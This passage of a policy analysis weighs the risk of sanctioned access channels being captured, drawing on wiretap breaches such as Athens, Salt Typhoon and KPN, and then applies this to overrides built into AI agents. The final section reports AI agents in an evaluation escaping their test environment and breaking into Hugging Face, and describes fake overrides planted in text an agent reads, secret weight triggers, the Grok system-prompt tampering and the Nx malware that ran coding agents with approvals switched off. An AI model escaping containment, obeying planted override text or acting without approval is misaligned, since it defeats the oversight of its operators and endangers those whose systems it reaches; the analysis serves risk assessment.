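The main objection to the neglect view is compatible with most of this evidence. Even if better security would have prevented both breaches, carriers had years to provide it and regulators had years to insist on it. If people keep neglecting a safeguard, that neglect affects how well the channel works in practice. Doctors distinguish between perfect and typical use of contraceptives, which fail much more often in typical use. Someone deciding whether to build an access channel likewise needs to know how well it works in typical use.

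The regulators' record considerably strengthens this objection. In the late 1990s the FCC declined to require specific defences for wiretap systems, and CISA later withheld the 2022 report. Regulators then had a very strong reason to act when hackers reached the wiretap systems of major carriers and targeted the phone of a future president, but the security duty that followed lasted only ten months.

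Defenders of the channel can reply that other industries have overcome bad habits. Commercial flying was once dangerous, and over several decades airlines, manufacturers and regulators made it extremely safe. They did it with compulsory inspections, flight recorders and independent investigators who publish their findings. Pilots can also report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from punishment. Aviation therefore combined the binding rules Gomez wanted with the kind of cooperation Carr wanted.

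The comparison shows that an industry can stop neglecting safety, but wiretapping lacks some of the conditions that helped aviation. Unlike a plane crash, an illegal tap can go unnoticed for months. The administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was the closest American equivalent to the crash investigators.

Most of aviation's safety progress was also in preventing accidents. Deliberate attacks are harder to prevent through engineering, because attackers can study an airline's defences and adapt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock the captain out and then crashed the plane, killing everyone on board.

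### What carriers have shown since 2024

Most of the public evidence that American carriers have improved their security comes from the carriers. When the FCC rescinded its ruling, it announced that providers had "demonstrated a strengthened cybersecurity posture" (FCC (2025)). Leon Kenworthy, the head of its cybersecurity division, called the January rules "redundant" because of what the industry had already done. But the order's account of these improvements relies mainly on an October 2025 letter from the trade associations' lawyers.

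According to the letter, carriers were patching faster, reviewing who could access their systems, searching harder for intruders and closing unnecessary outbound connections. They had also set up new ways to share information about threats. These sensible steps address the methods that Salt Typhoon used. But the FCC's summary attributes them to "some" providers, "where practical and commensurate with the risk". It does not give the number of devices patched or the share of administrators using multifactor authentication, and it cites no outside test.

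None of the listed steps is specific to the wiretap systems. The carriers did not promise to compare running taps with court orders, or to switch off wiretap functions at facilities with no active taps, as Blaze had asked. Better security elsewhere in the network should help protect these systems, but it would not reveal a tap that an intruder had already started.

A carrier's report that it has detected no attacks is also not enough to show that none occurred. CTIA said in 2024 that AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and UScellular had detected no one using SS7 or Diameter to track the location of people in the United States since 2018. 404 Media reported that this conflicted with Briggs's account of recent attacks. Both statements could be true, because a carrier with poor monitoring may miss attacks. Vodafone Greece's exchanges were used to tap the prime minister's phone, and the company detected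 nothing for most of that time.

The FCC acknowledged in its November 2025 order that hackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities Salt Typhoon had targeted, though it did not say where. Three months later, nobody had confirmed that the group was out of American networks. The most concrete public success, T-Mobile's, came in 2024, before the carriers made these commitments.

Binding orders also have to be enforced, as the House committee's findings about the Chinese state-owned carriers show. Someone would have to check that carriers were meeting a security duty.

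In September 2026, nearly two years after the breach became public, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a government-industry group to write best practices for telecom security. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reported that the practices would be voluntary.

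## What the intruders could have done without an intercept function

The same speech can be quoted to blame Salt Typhoon on the wiretap channel or on neglected security. Cantwell (2025), in *Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A*, told a Senate hearing that the carriers' wiretap systems had become "an open door for Chinese intelligence". The senator then cited officials who blamed the carriers for neglecting rudimentary security, and mentioned router patches that had been available for seven years. But hackers who came in through unpatched routers didn't need the wiretap systems to get into the networks.

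The wiretap systems may still have made the breach worse once the hackers were inside. To find out, we can ask, for each harm, what would have happened without the intercept function.

### Way in, tool and prize

A sanctioned access channel can contribute to a breach in three ways:

- It is a way in if intruders enter the network through it. The test is whether closing the channel would have kept them out.
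- It is a tool if intruders use its powers, for example to copy calls. The test is whether they could have done the same thing by other means.
- It is a prize if it holds something worth stealing. The test is whether that thing would have existed, in the same place, without the channel.

These tests need a realistic picture of a network without the intercept function. Police tapped telephones long before CALEA and would presumably have continued without it. Comparing the breaches with a world that has no wiretaps would make the function look more harmful than it was.

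### Whether the Athens intruders could have copied calls themselves

In Athens the intercept function was a tool that the intruders could use only after gaining control of the exchange, because the RES was software inside it. Vodafone ran no lawful taps through the RES, so it had no list of targets to steal. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More on Greek Wiretapping* (2006) argued that an insider could have done much less damage without the lawful intercept system. That is surely true of most insiders, but these intruders were unusually capable.

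Bellovin (2006), in *Greek cellular wiretapping scandal*, pointed out that the intruders had to switch on the intercept function and also needed software to hide it. Bellovin, who knew telephone switches well, thought such software would be hard for anyone to write, especially someone who was not a switch developer. Bellovin also thought the intruders probably had a test lab with Ericsson equipment and help from insiders at Ericsson, Vodafone or both.

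A team with those resources could probably have written its own code to copy calls. An exchange connects streams of speech, and Prevelakis and Spinellis mention that manufacturers had added features such as conferencing, which joins several people to one call. The intruders might have adapted conferencing to add a silent listener. Eavesdropping through an exchange is also older than CALEA. Landau quotes a 1980s New York Times report that hackers who knew the right commands could listen in on calls through the telephone companies' new computer-controlled switches.

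Without an intercept function, the intruders would have had more work to do, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. Prevelakis and Spinellis call the hack complex but the taps themselves straightforward. The taps were straightforward because Ericsson's programmers had already written and tested the code that copies a live call. The intruders would have had to write that code themselves and fit it into the exchange's small correction areas. If they wanted the taps for the Olympics, a few extra months of programming could have made them miss the Games, unless they had started long before.

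It is harder to judge whether anyone would have noticed. The intruders would have had to write their own code to copy calls and run it inside the software that handles everyone's calls, where a mistake could cut people off or garble their conversations. They were discovered because one of their updates stopped text messages, and writing more code would have given them more chances to make a similar mistake.

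On the other hand, using the RES left clues that the intruders had to hide, such as active interception software in an exchange with no lawful taps. If they had written their own interception code, it would not have left those particular clues. The calls to the shadow phones would have appeared in Vodafone's records either way, but Vodafone wasn't checking for them.

Less skilled intruders would have gained much more from a complete wiretap system. Spinellis (2006), in *A Malfeasant Design for Lawful Interception*, criticised Ericsson for running the IMS, the part staff use to order taps, on top of its general software for managing exchanges. That software included a command terminal and a file transfer program, and it shared a computer with several other large programs. A flaw in any of them might have let an intruder order taps. The Athens intruders can't have used this route, because Vodafone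 had not bought the IMS. At a carrier that had bought it, an intruder might have needed only to fill in a form, although an audit could then have found the tap.

### Whether the American wiretap systems let the hackers in

Some of the strongest claims about Salt Typhoon treat the wiretap systems as the intruders' way in. The Washington Times reported that Blaze told Congress CALEA had made the hack possible. Months after the FBI's briefing, JED (2025), a defence electronics magazine, reported that Landau believed the attack exploited weaknesses that came directly from CALEA.

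Landau's 2024 article suggests that the hackers might have got in through the wiretap arrangements themselves. Because they breached several carriers, they might have started at one of the companies that pass wiretap results from carriers to the police. No public evidence supports this. At the two victims for which the FBI has described the order of events, the hackers were in other parts of the network before they reached the wiretap systems.

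The intruders had plenty of other ways into the networks. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the company that made many of the routers, found that hackers had entered Cisco devices with stolen logins in all but one of the incidents it investigated. Cisco has an interest in blaming passwords rather than its products, and the American agencies give more weight to known flaws in routers. Hackers could use either method on a network that had no wiretap system. At one carrier, they took over an administrator's account. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, said that this single account could reach more than 100,000 routers, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

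Removing the wiretap systems would therefore have kept the hackers out of few, if any, of these networks. The systems could still have caused break-ins by attracting the hackers. An engineer familiar with the hack said any hostile state would want the wiretap data, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024).

But these hackers wanted much more than wiretap data. They collected call records indiscriminately and broke into hotels and transport companies. Laura Galante, the US intelligence agencies' senior cyber official until January 2025, told a House subcommittee later that year that the hackers had studied the networks of nine telecom companies to build a lasting intelligence capability (*Testimony by Laura Galante*, 2025). Hackers with that aim would very probably have attacked American carriers even without an intercept function.

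### What the hackers could have taken anyway

A list of the people under surveillance exists only because someone orders surveillance, and intruders could not reconstruct it from anything else in a carrier's network. Billing records show whom a suspected spy called, but not whether the FBI was listening. Landau compared stealing the wiretap orders to putting Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, in charge of the FBI's work against Russian spies.

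Without the intercept function, carriers would still have kept some lists, like the PacBell databases that Kevin Poulsen got into before CALEA. CALEA does not require Google to build wiretaps into its email service, but Google has to answer court orders and so has records of them. Chinese hackers who broke into Google's servers around 2009 reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, according to a Washington Post report that Landau quotes.

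CALEA therefore added to the harm mostly by concentrating information in a central database, which gives a thief far more than a local work centre did. How much more the hackers got from AT&T or Verizon is unknown, because officials have not said how many orders the hackers saw.

The hackers could have stolen billing records of calls from a network with no intercept function. They could have located phones there too, because a mobile network has to track roughly where a phone is to deliver a call to it. Neuberger said the hackers could locate millions of people, far more than anyone would be monitoring through a wiretap system.

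The records may also have helped the hackers decide whom to listen to. According to Fortune (2024), Neuberger said officials believed the hackers wanted to identify the owners of phones and then spy on the calls and texts of those who were "government targets of interest". They could have identified the owners without access to a wiretap system.

**Calls and texts.** The evidence is weakest for the harm that most resembles Athens. Even if the hackers ordered taps through the intercept function, they might have managed without it. They could have copied traffic at the routers with a standard feature called traffic mirroring, which hackers turned on in some cases, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Cisco Talos found that the hackers also had their own tool, which it called JumbledPath. It recorded traffic on a distant router, sent the recording back through a chain of other machines and tried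 to erase the logs along the way.

These methods copy a router's traffic. To record a senator's phone calls this way, the hackers would have had to find a router that carried the calls, pick them out of an enormous amount of other traffic, deal with any encryption and keep up as the senator moved around. An intercept function does most of this automatically. Cisco Talos does not report finding any recorded calls, and it thinks the hackers captured some of the traffic to steal more logins.

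Other evidence suggests that foreign spies can listen without a wiretap system. According to Wyden (2025), a CISA official told the FCC that foreign surveillance through American carriers' networks had included "the monitoring of voice and text messages". The official relied partly on non-public reports, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works or how many people it has affected. Galante testified that the hackers' access to many layers of the network let them steal politicians' calls and texts, and did not mention wiretap systems. The omission is only weak evidence that those systems weren't involved, because public testimony may leave out classified details.

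The number of victims doesn't show whether the hackers used the intercept function either. Neuberger thought they had stolen the communications of fewer than 100 people. They could have tapped that many people through the intercept function, but a large and patient team could also have done so through the routers.

### The added risk of an intercept function

The added risk of a channel is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. This equals the harm of the whole breach only if the intruders would otherwise have stayed out or achieved nothing. The table gives a judgement of each harm with and without the channel.

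| Harm | Role of the function | Likely result without it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped calls in Athens | Tool | The same intruders could have tapped calls, but with more work and probably a higher chance of discovery | Moderate |
| Entry into American carriers | Not the way in at two victims, unknown at the others | The hackers would have entered most of the same networks | High |
| Stolen American wiretap information | Prize | The hackers would have found smaller, scattered lists | High about the role, moderate about the result |
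| Stolen American call records and locations | Probably none | The hackers would have taken about as much | High |
| Stolen American calls and texts | Tool or none | The hackers would probably have reached some of them, with more effort | Low |

To illustrate the subtraction with invented numbers, suppose a carrier has a 10% chance of a serious break-in each year, and a break-in does 100 units of harm if the carrier has an intercept function and 70 if it doesn't. The expected harm is 10 units a year with the function and 7 without it, so the function adds 3. If the function also attracts attackers and raises the chance of a break-in to 12%, the expected harm with it is 12 units and the function adds 5. A fairly small increase in spies' interest can therefore add almost as much harm as their use of the function once they are inside.

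Counting all of Salt Typhoon's harm against CALEA greatly overstates the risk the law added, because the largest theft by volume, of call records, probably had nothing to do with wiretapping. But volume is a poor measure of damage. A few thousand wiretap orders could be worth more to Chinese intelligence than a million Americans' call records, and their theft is the part of the loss that most clearly depended on the wiretap system.

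The added risk also depends on what the attackers can already do. The Athens intruders could rewrite an exchange's software, so a ready-made tapping function saved them work. Someone with only a stolen password might be able to read a carrier's records but need that function to listen to its customers. Assessing an AI override requires the same comparison of what a thief could make an agent do with and without it.

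## How often sanctioned access channels are captured

The risk a channel adds depends on how likely someone is to capture it. To estimate that base rate, we need to count the less famous captures along with Athens and Salt Typhoon, and the channels that nobody has captured.

### Surveillance records at the FBI and Google

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries from a system on its network. The system was unclassified, according to a notice to Congress that the Associated Press obtained, as reported in The Indiana Lawyer's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information*. The notice said the system held personal information about people under investigation and the results of pen-register and trap-and-trace surveillance, which records the numbers a phone calls and the numbers that call it.

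HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a "Major Cyber Incident"* identifies the system as DCS-3000, or Red Hook. That name comes from press reports, not from the published parts of the notice, but the description fits. In an internal document from 2007, the FBI (2008) said that most field offices used DCS-3000 to collect this kind of data. The software sorted incoming data by target number, saved it in a text file for each target, and sent it to a database at headquarters.

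DCS-3000 is therefore at the police end of the wiretap channel. An intruder who read its files would learn whom the FBI was watching and whom those people called, but not what they said. Nothing public suggests an intruder could start a tap from it, so this case counts as exposure.

The intruders got past the FBI's security controls through the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor. On 23 March senior Justice Department officials classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. This legal category covers breaches that are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or that expose a lot of personal information. The FBI confirmed the classification and that the intruders got in through a third party, in a statement quoted in CPO Magazine's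 *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident*.

The notice did not name a culprit or describe what the intruders had taken. Press reports say investigators suspect hackers linked to the Chinese government. ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as ‘Major Incident’* reports that China denies involvement and that the FBI found the techniques consistent with Salt Typhoon's. The passages that Bloomberg and the Associated Press quoted make no such comparison. Fox News placed the breach in the bureau's systems in the Virgin Islands, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). If that is right, the intruders may have seen only a small part of the FBI's data.

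The evidence about Google is weaker. Google disclosed in 2010 that hackers had broken into its network. Three years later the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed officials, that the hackers had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance, some of them issued under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* says the Post could not establish how much the hackers had learned.

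Google declined to comment on the report. Dave Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, seemed to corroborate it, but then explained that he had been repeating what he had read (iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*). He said he had also read that investigators found the hackers got in through a system Google had built to comply with search warrants. That would make the system both their way in and their target, but the claim is second-hand and he did not say who the investigators were. The reported theft counts as exposure, and it probably happened, since the Post had more than one official as a source.

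### Huawei's access at KPN

When KPN, a large Dutch carrier, was considering handing the management of its core mobile network to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, it asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks. Capgemini concluded in a secret 2010 report that Huawei's staff could listen to KPN's mobile numbers without authorisation, control or limit, both from KPN's buildings and from China. The staff also knew which numbers were being tapped, according to Computer Weekly's *Reports raise alarm over Huawei access to Dutch networks*. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published findings from the report in April 2021.

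Capgemini found that Huawei's staff could eavesdrop, but it could not tell whether they had, because nobody had kept a record of any eavesdropping and the software was entirely in Chinese. TelecomTV's *KPN shaken to the core by Huawei espionage allegations* goes beyond this evidence in stating that they "could, and did" eavesdrop.

Huawei denies spying. KPN replied that in all those years nobody had established that Huawei stole customer data or tapped calls. This may well be true, but without records, such theft or tapping would have been very hard to establish.

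If Huawei staff knew which numbers were under surveillance and were not entitled to know, that would be capture even if nobody at Huawei listened to a call. It would be overreach by a contractor, resulting in exposure of the monitored numbers. It is less clear whether the listening software used KPN's intercept function or was a separate maintenance tool.

The Dutch telecoms regulator responded by testing KPN's wiretap system as it stood in 2021, so the test could not establish what had happened in 2009 or 2010. The regulator fined KPN €450,000, according to *Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat. It was satisfied with what it called the "front door", because only KPN decided who got access. But some system administrators had no personal accounts and had not gone through the required background check. They could give themselves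 full control of the system and delete the logs anonymously, the Dutch technology magazine Computable reported. KPN therefore could not find out who had looked at wiretap data or whether they had permission.

Two of KPN's competitors also had security failings. The same regulator, now called RDI, fined the Dutch Vodafone company €2.25 million for failings in 2021 and 2022 (*Beschikking tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete en publicatie*, 2024). Three systems that processed wiretap orders had no individual logins, did not lock after three wrong passwords, and had no external logging or detection switched on. Unauthorised people could also easily get into the room that housed wiretap data. *Netherlands*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the regulator fined another operator €1.5 million in October 2025. teiss (2025) names that operator as Odido and reports that the regulator considers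 the risks there resolved.

The Dutch regulator has now fined all three of the country's mobile network operators over the security of their wiretap systems. These fines are better evidence than the NSA's switch tests, which are known from a private conversation, because the regulator published its findings and they cover every mobile network in the country. But the fines were for poor protection, not for an actual capture.

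### Forged emergency requests

The emergency data request is a sanctioned access channel that criminals have captured many times. When police ask a technology company for a user's data, they usually have a court order or subpoena. If someone's life is in danger, they can send an emergency data request instead, and the company may answer without waiting for a court. Gizmodo notes that these requests also skip companies' usual internal review.

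Criminals capture these channels by impersonating police, which requires little skill. A criminal breaks into a police force's email account, or buys access to one, and writes to a tech company claiming that a suicide or shooting is imminent. The company may send back a user's name, home address, phone number and login records within hours. Kodex, which builds portals for handling police requests, says members of two hacking groups, several of them teenagers, obtained data from Apple, Meta and Discord this way in 2021. Gizmodo reported that one company that received a forged request confirmed it had investigated and told law enforcement about the compromised email account.

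Many security experts called forged police data requests "a fundamentally unfixable problem", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent, disagreed and co-founded Kodex to screen them out, partly by rating how trustworthy each police authority is. But hackers then broke into police accounts on Kodex, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in Slashdot's *Hackers Compromise Accounts of Kodex, Company That Vets Police Data Requests*. TechSpot reports that a member of one group told a reporter it had sent requests through Kodex until it was locked out. More than 80% of listed companies still accept requests by email, according to Kodex, which sells the alternative.

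Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access*, found a seller offering American police email accounts for $1,000 each and access to Kodex for $2,000. An advertisement doesn't prove the accounts work, but the prices are low for something that could open the records of many large companies.

As with the Clipper Chip, the number of authorised users makes this channel hard to protect, because a criminal needs only one compromised account. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the roughly 17,000 American police forces has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of an email account that a company would trust. The chance that at least one force loses an account that year is then 1 − 0.9999^17,000, or about 82%.

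Each forged request does much less damage than a captured wiretap system, because the criminal gets one person's data instead of every target's. Counting the two equally would be misleading.

### Which cases belong in the count

Setting the forged requests aside, at least six channels have been reported captured since 2004. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Channel | Form of capture | Evidence | Is it a carrier's wiretap system? |
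|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | Subversion, possibly with overreach by an ally | Investigators recovered the intruders' code | Yes |
| Two American carriers, by 2024 | Exposure, possibly more | The FBI confirmed that hackers reached the systems | Yes |
| KPN, around 2009 | Overreach and exposure | Consultants found the access, but KPN and Huawei deny any spying | Yes, though the listening tool may have been separate |
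| Google, by 2010 | Exposure | Unnamed officials described it and Google declined to comment | No |
| FBI's DCS-3000, 2026 | Exposure | The FBI confirmed a breach but not what the intruders took | No, it belongs to the police |

Two of the six are not carriers. If Google is counted among the captures, the total number of channels has to include other technology companies that keep records of court orders, even those nobody has broken into. Otherwise the rate will be too high.

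A more recent case helps define what counts as a captured access channel. In November 2026, news outlets reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center, a database through which American police forces share warrants and criminal histories. The FBI had not publicly confirmed it, according to *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026). A breach could be very harmful, particularly if the intruders altered records that officers rely on when they stop someone.

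But this database is a police tool, with no ordinary users whose protections an officer's login bypasses. If it counted as a sanctioned access channel, so would almost every confidential database with a password, and the base rate would describe computer security in general.

### Channels with no known capture

Most of the world's carriers have never reported a captured wiretap system. T-Mobile is the best American example, because hackers got close but there is no public sign that they reached its wiretap system. For most other carriers, nobody outside the company knows whether anyone has tried to capture the system.

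Outside telecoms, some privileged controls have gone many years without a known theft or misuse. The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and no unauthorised person is known to have unlocked one. Since 2010 the top level of the internet's address system has relied on a master cryptographic key, which its custodians first replaced in 2018. They keep the key offline in safes at two American sites and use it only at ceremonies that several people attend and anyone can watch online. Nobody is known to have stolen the original key or a replacement.

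Controls can therefore go decades without being captured, at least when few people hold them, they stay off the network, and hardly anyone needs them in a hurry. Wiretap systems have none of these advantages, because many carriers need them, the systems have to connect to the networks they tap, and police use them every day.

A system can also have a clean security record even though its lock adds little protection. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the launch code for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. If Blair was right, guards and procedures kept those missiles safe, and the code contributed almost nothing.

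### Captures that nobody found or published

A capture enters the public record only if someone discovers it and someone then reveals it. Both steps often fail.

The Athens capture was discovered because of a botched update, and the problem at KPN because the company commissioned a risk analysis for a different purpose. The Dutch inspections suggest that insiders would be especially hard to catch. If several administrators share an account and can delete its log, one of them could copy the list of targets every week without leaving a usable trace, so the lack of a known capture at such a carrier is very weak evidence that none has happened.

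Captures can take years to become public. The Greek government kept the Athens case secret for eleven months. The report about Google's database came three years after Google disclosed the hack, and Capgemini's findings stayed secret for eleven years. The FBI case became public within weeks, but American agencies must by law tell Congress about major incidents within seven days of classifying them as major. Many carriers abroad have no comparable duty to tell the public. The count for the last few years is therefore probably the least complete.

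The count may also be biased upward, because journalists and officials sometimes report a capture that turns out to be smaller than it sounded, or not to have happened. KPN might be an example. Such mistakes are probably rarer than undiscovered captures, but in a list of only six cases, one or two would matter.

### A worked estimate

If captures happen at a constant average rate of *r* per channel per year, the chance that a channel is captured at least once in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. When *r* is small, this is almost the same as compounding a fixed yearly chance of *r*.

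The cases above include six known captures. If these occurred over 2,000 operator-years, equivalent to 100 large carriers over 20 years, the rate of known captures is 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3% a year. The 2,000 is an assumption, and it doesn't account for the two channels that are not carriers. If only one capture in five is discovered and published, the true number would be 30 and the true rate 1.5% a year. At that rate, a single channel would have a 14% chance of capture over ten years.

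These results change a great deal with the inputs. In each of the following rows except the first, one input differs from that calculation.

| Inputs | Captures per channel per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Six known captures, 2,000 operator-years, one in five known | 1.5% | 14% |
| All captures known | 0.3% | 3% |
| One in twenty known | 6% | 45% |
| 20,000 operator-years | 0.15% | 1.5% |
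| Only the three confirmed captures at carriers | 0.75% | 7% |

A tenfold error in either the share of captures that become known or the number of operator-years changes the estimated rate tenfold. The number of operator-years is easier to correct, because a patient researcher could count the world's carriers and find out when each one installed a wiretap function. The share of captures that become known is a guess, and searching news reports won't improve it because the unknown captures don't appear in them.

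Random audits could replace the guess. If auditors examined the wiretap systems of 100 carriers and found five past captures, only one of which was public, it would be reasonable to estimate that one in five captures becomes public. The Dutch inspections came closest to this, but tested whether operators had the required safeguards and did not try to reconstruct who had used the systems in earlier years. Even a good audit could not reconstruct that use where the logs are missing.

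For an override on a widely used AI agent, the most valuable wiretap systems are probably a better comparison than the average carrier's. A small rural operator has a wiretap function, but few foreign spies care whom it is tapping.

If intruders capture three of the four most valuable targets within 30 years, one in four survives, so e^(−30*r*) = 0.25. This gives a capture rate of about 4.6% a year and a 37% chance of capture over ten years. That annual rate is three times the first one, even without correcting for undiscovered captures.

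For a rough estimate using real channels, the four could be the wiretap systems of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, plus the FBI's DCS-3000. CALEA gave carriers until 1998 to comply, so the period is about 28 years. In 2024, the FBI discussed the wiretap systems of two victims, but it has not said whether they were AT&T and Verizon. If they were, three of the four channels have been captured.

The 37% is unreliable, partly because anyone who picks the four targets today knows which ones hackers reached and may call a target valuable because someone broke into it. A list drawn up in 1998 might have included several channels that are still intact. With only four channels, even a random sample of independent ones would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 82% over ten years. These four aren't independent, because the same group broke into both carriers.

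The estimate of 4.6% a year also fits the capture dates poorly. If that had been the rate since 1998, the chance of all four channels going 20 years without a capture would be only about 2.5%, yet no capture of any of them before 2019 is publicly known. Using approximate capture dates gives a lower rate. If hackers reached the two carriers' systems in 2023, say, and the FBI's in 2026, the four channels spent a total of about 106 years without a known capture. Three captures in 106 years is 2.8% a year, or about a 25% chance of capture over ten years.

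The first 20 years were quiet, probably because intruders captured some of these systems without anyone noticing or because the rate has since gone up. Either explanation would make 25% too low as a forecast.

### Why AI makes a constant rate doubtful

Past capture rates reflect the skills and staff attackers had at the time. The Athens operation needed programmers who knew PLEX. Very few people did, so an intelligence service that wanted to do the same thing elsewhere had to recruit or train them. AI models can now read unfamiliar code, find flaws in it and write programs that exploit them, so a shortage of specialists protects carriers much less than it did in 2004.

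AI also makes attempts take less effort. A criminal can use it to write convincing emergency requests in the style of many police forces, and a spy agency can use it to probe many carriers at once. Some channels that look safe in the historical record may have been safe only because nobody thought they were worth a skilled team's time.

AI also helps defenders. A carrier could have an AI model compare its active wiretaps with its court orders every hour, or search its switches for flaws before a spy does. But the carrier still has to install the repairs, and attackers need only one unpatched flaw, so attackers may benefit sooner.

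The difference could be large. If the 1.5% annual rate from the first calculation doubled every two years, the chance of capture over ten years would rise from 14% to 74%. If better defences halved the rate every two years instead, the chance would fall to 4%. Both speeds are invented, though neither is absurd. The range from 4% to 74% is wider than the range from 14% to 37% that came from changing the comparison class.

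Captures may also come in clusters. Many carriers buy the same equipment, so an AI model that finds a flaw in one manufacturer's wiretap software could give an attacker a way into dozens of networks in the same month. The average rate over a century might be modest even if a few years were disastrous, so twenty years without a capture would give a carrier little assurance about the next year.

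## How an override could be built into an AI agent and what a thief would need

The risk that someone captures an override also depends on where the developer puts it. An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it. The model is a huge file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The program passes text to the model, reads the text that comes back, and carries out any commands in it, such as opening a file or sending an email.

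An override could be an instruction in the text the agent reads, a setting in its program or a secret trigger in its model's weights. The developer could also write the program so that it suspends a constraint only after checking a signed order. There is no public sign that anyone has built a law-following agent with any of these overrides, but people, and in some cases AI agents, have misused similar controls.

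| Form of override | What a thief needs | Who holds it | What trace misuse would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the text the model reads | Permission to edit that text, or a convincing imitation of it | The developer's staff and the company that deploys the agent | The text itself, if the program saves it |
| A setting in the program | Control of the account or computer that runs the program | Whoever operates the agent | A changed file or command, on a computer the thief may control |
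| A secret trigger in the weights | The trigger, or something close enough to it | Whoever trained the model, and anyone who has seen the trigger used | An odd phrase in the saved text, which few people would recognise |
| A signed order that the program checks | The signing key, a deceived signer or control of the program | A few officials or employees | An order in the agent's log, unless the thief has altered the program |

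### An instruction in the text

Most chatbots and agents start from a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer or the deploying company places ahead of the user's words. An override could be a sentence in that prompt telling the agent to disregard the law for a particular task. The developer would also have to train the agent to make an exception for that instruction, because a law-following agent would otherwise refuse it like any other illegal order.

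That exception is the weak point, because a model receives everything as text and can judge who wrote a passage only from its wording and position. A thief who can't edit the system prompt could put a fake override somewhere else, such as in an email the agent will read, and hope the model mistakes it for the real one. Developers train models to resist this trick, but such training is less reliable than a password check.

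An employee with access to an AI's system prompt can change its behaviour without having to trick it. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that an employee made the change without the normal code review. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier episode that February.

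This was overreach by an insider. One person's edit to a privileged text changed Grok's answers to everyone on X, but it didn't suspend a legal constraint. The change was unusually easy to notice because Grok answers in public, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users spotted the problem. If someone used an override to make one agent commit fraud, the public wouldn't see it happen.

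xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without a review, but didn't say what had happened to the people responsible (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). It also began publishing Grok's system prompts. Review should stop an employee acting alone. Publication is less useful for an override, because outsiders can't easily confirm that the published text is the one the model reads, and a government is unlikely to publish a secret order.

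### A setting in the program

The program around a model often has safeguards of its own. It may ask the user for approval before the agent runs a command, or use a classifier, a separate model that flags and blocks dangerous requests. The developer can make any of these optional. But a setting could remove a constraint trained into the model's weights only by loading other weights, from a version of the model that never had it.

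Developers already use settings that suspend safeguards. OpenAI switches some off when it measures how well its models can hack, because the safeguards would otherwise hide what the models can do. In July 2026, agents in one of these evaluations escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that its public products have. It believes the safeguards in those products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe.

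OpenAI itself used that setting for its intended purpose, and the agents still did something that OpenAI neither wanted nor expected. The suspended safeguards covered hacking, not the law in general, but the case suggests that an override could do harm even if nobody stole it.

A thief who already controls the account that runs an agent can change its settings without stealing any further secret. On 26 and 27 August 2025, attackers with a stolen publishing token released eight malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. They stayed online for about five hours and twenty minutes, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025). On each computer that installed one, a script looked for AI coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon that the owner already used (Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*). It then used them to search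 for material worth stealing. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way. HackerNoobTips, a less established source, adds that the script started the agents with dangerous permission options, which let an agent act without approval.

This impersonation took very little effort. The script ran under the owner's account, so the agents' programs treated its commands as the owner's. The attack resembled the use of a stolen override because someone without the right to do so used a built-in option to remove a safeguard. But any user of these agents may turn off the approval step, so the option gave the attackers no power that ordinary users lack. Each model could also still refuse the request, which an override would prevent.

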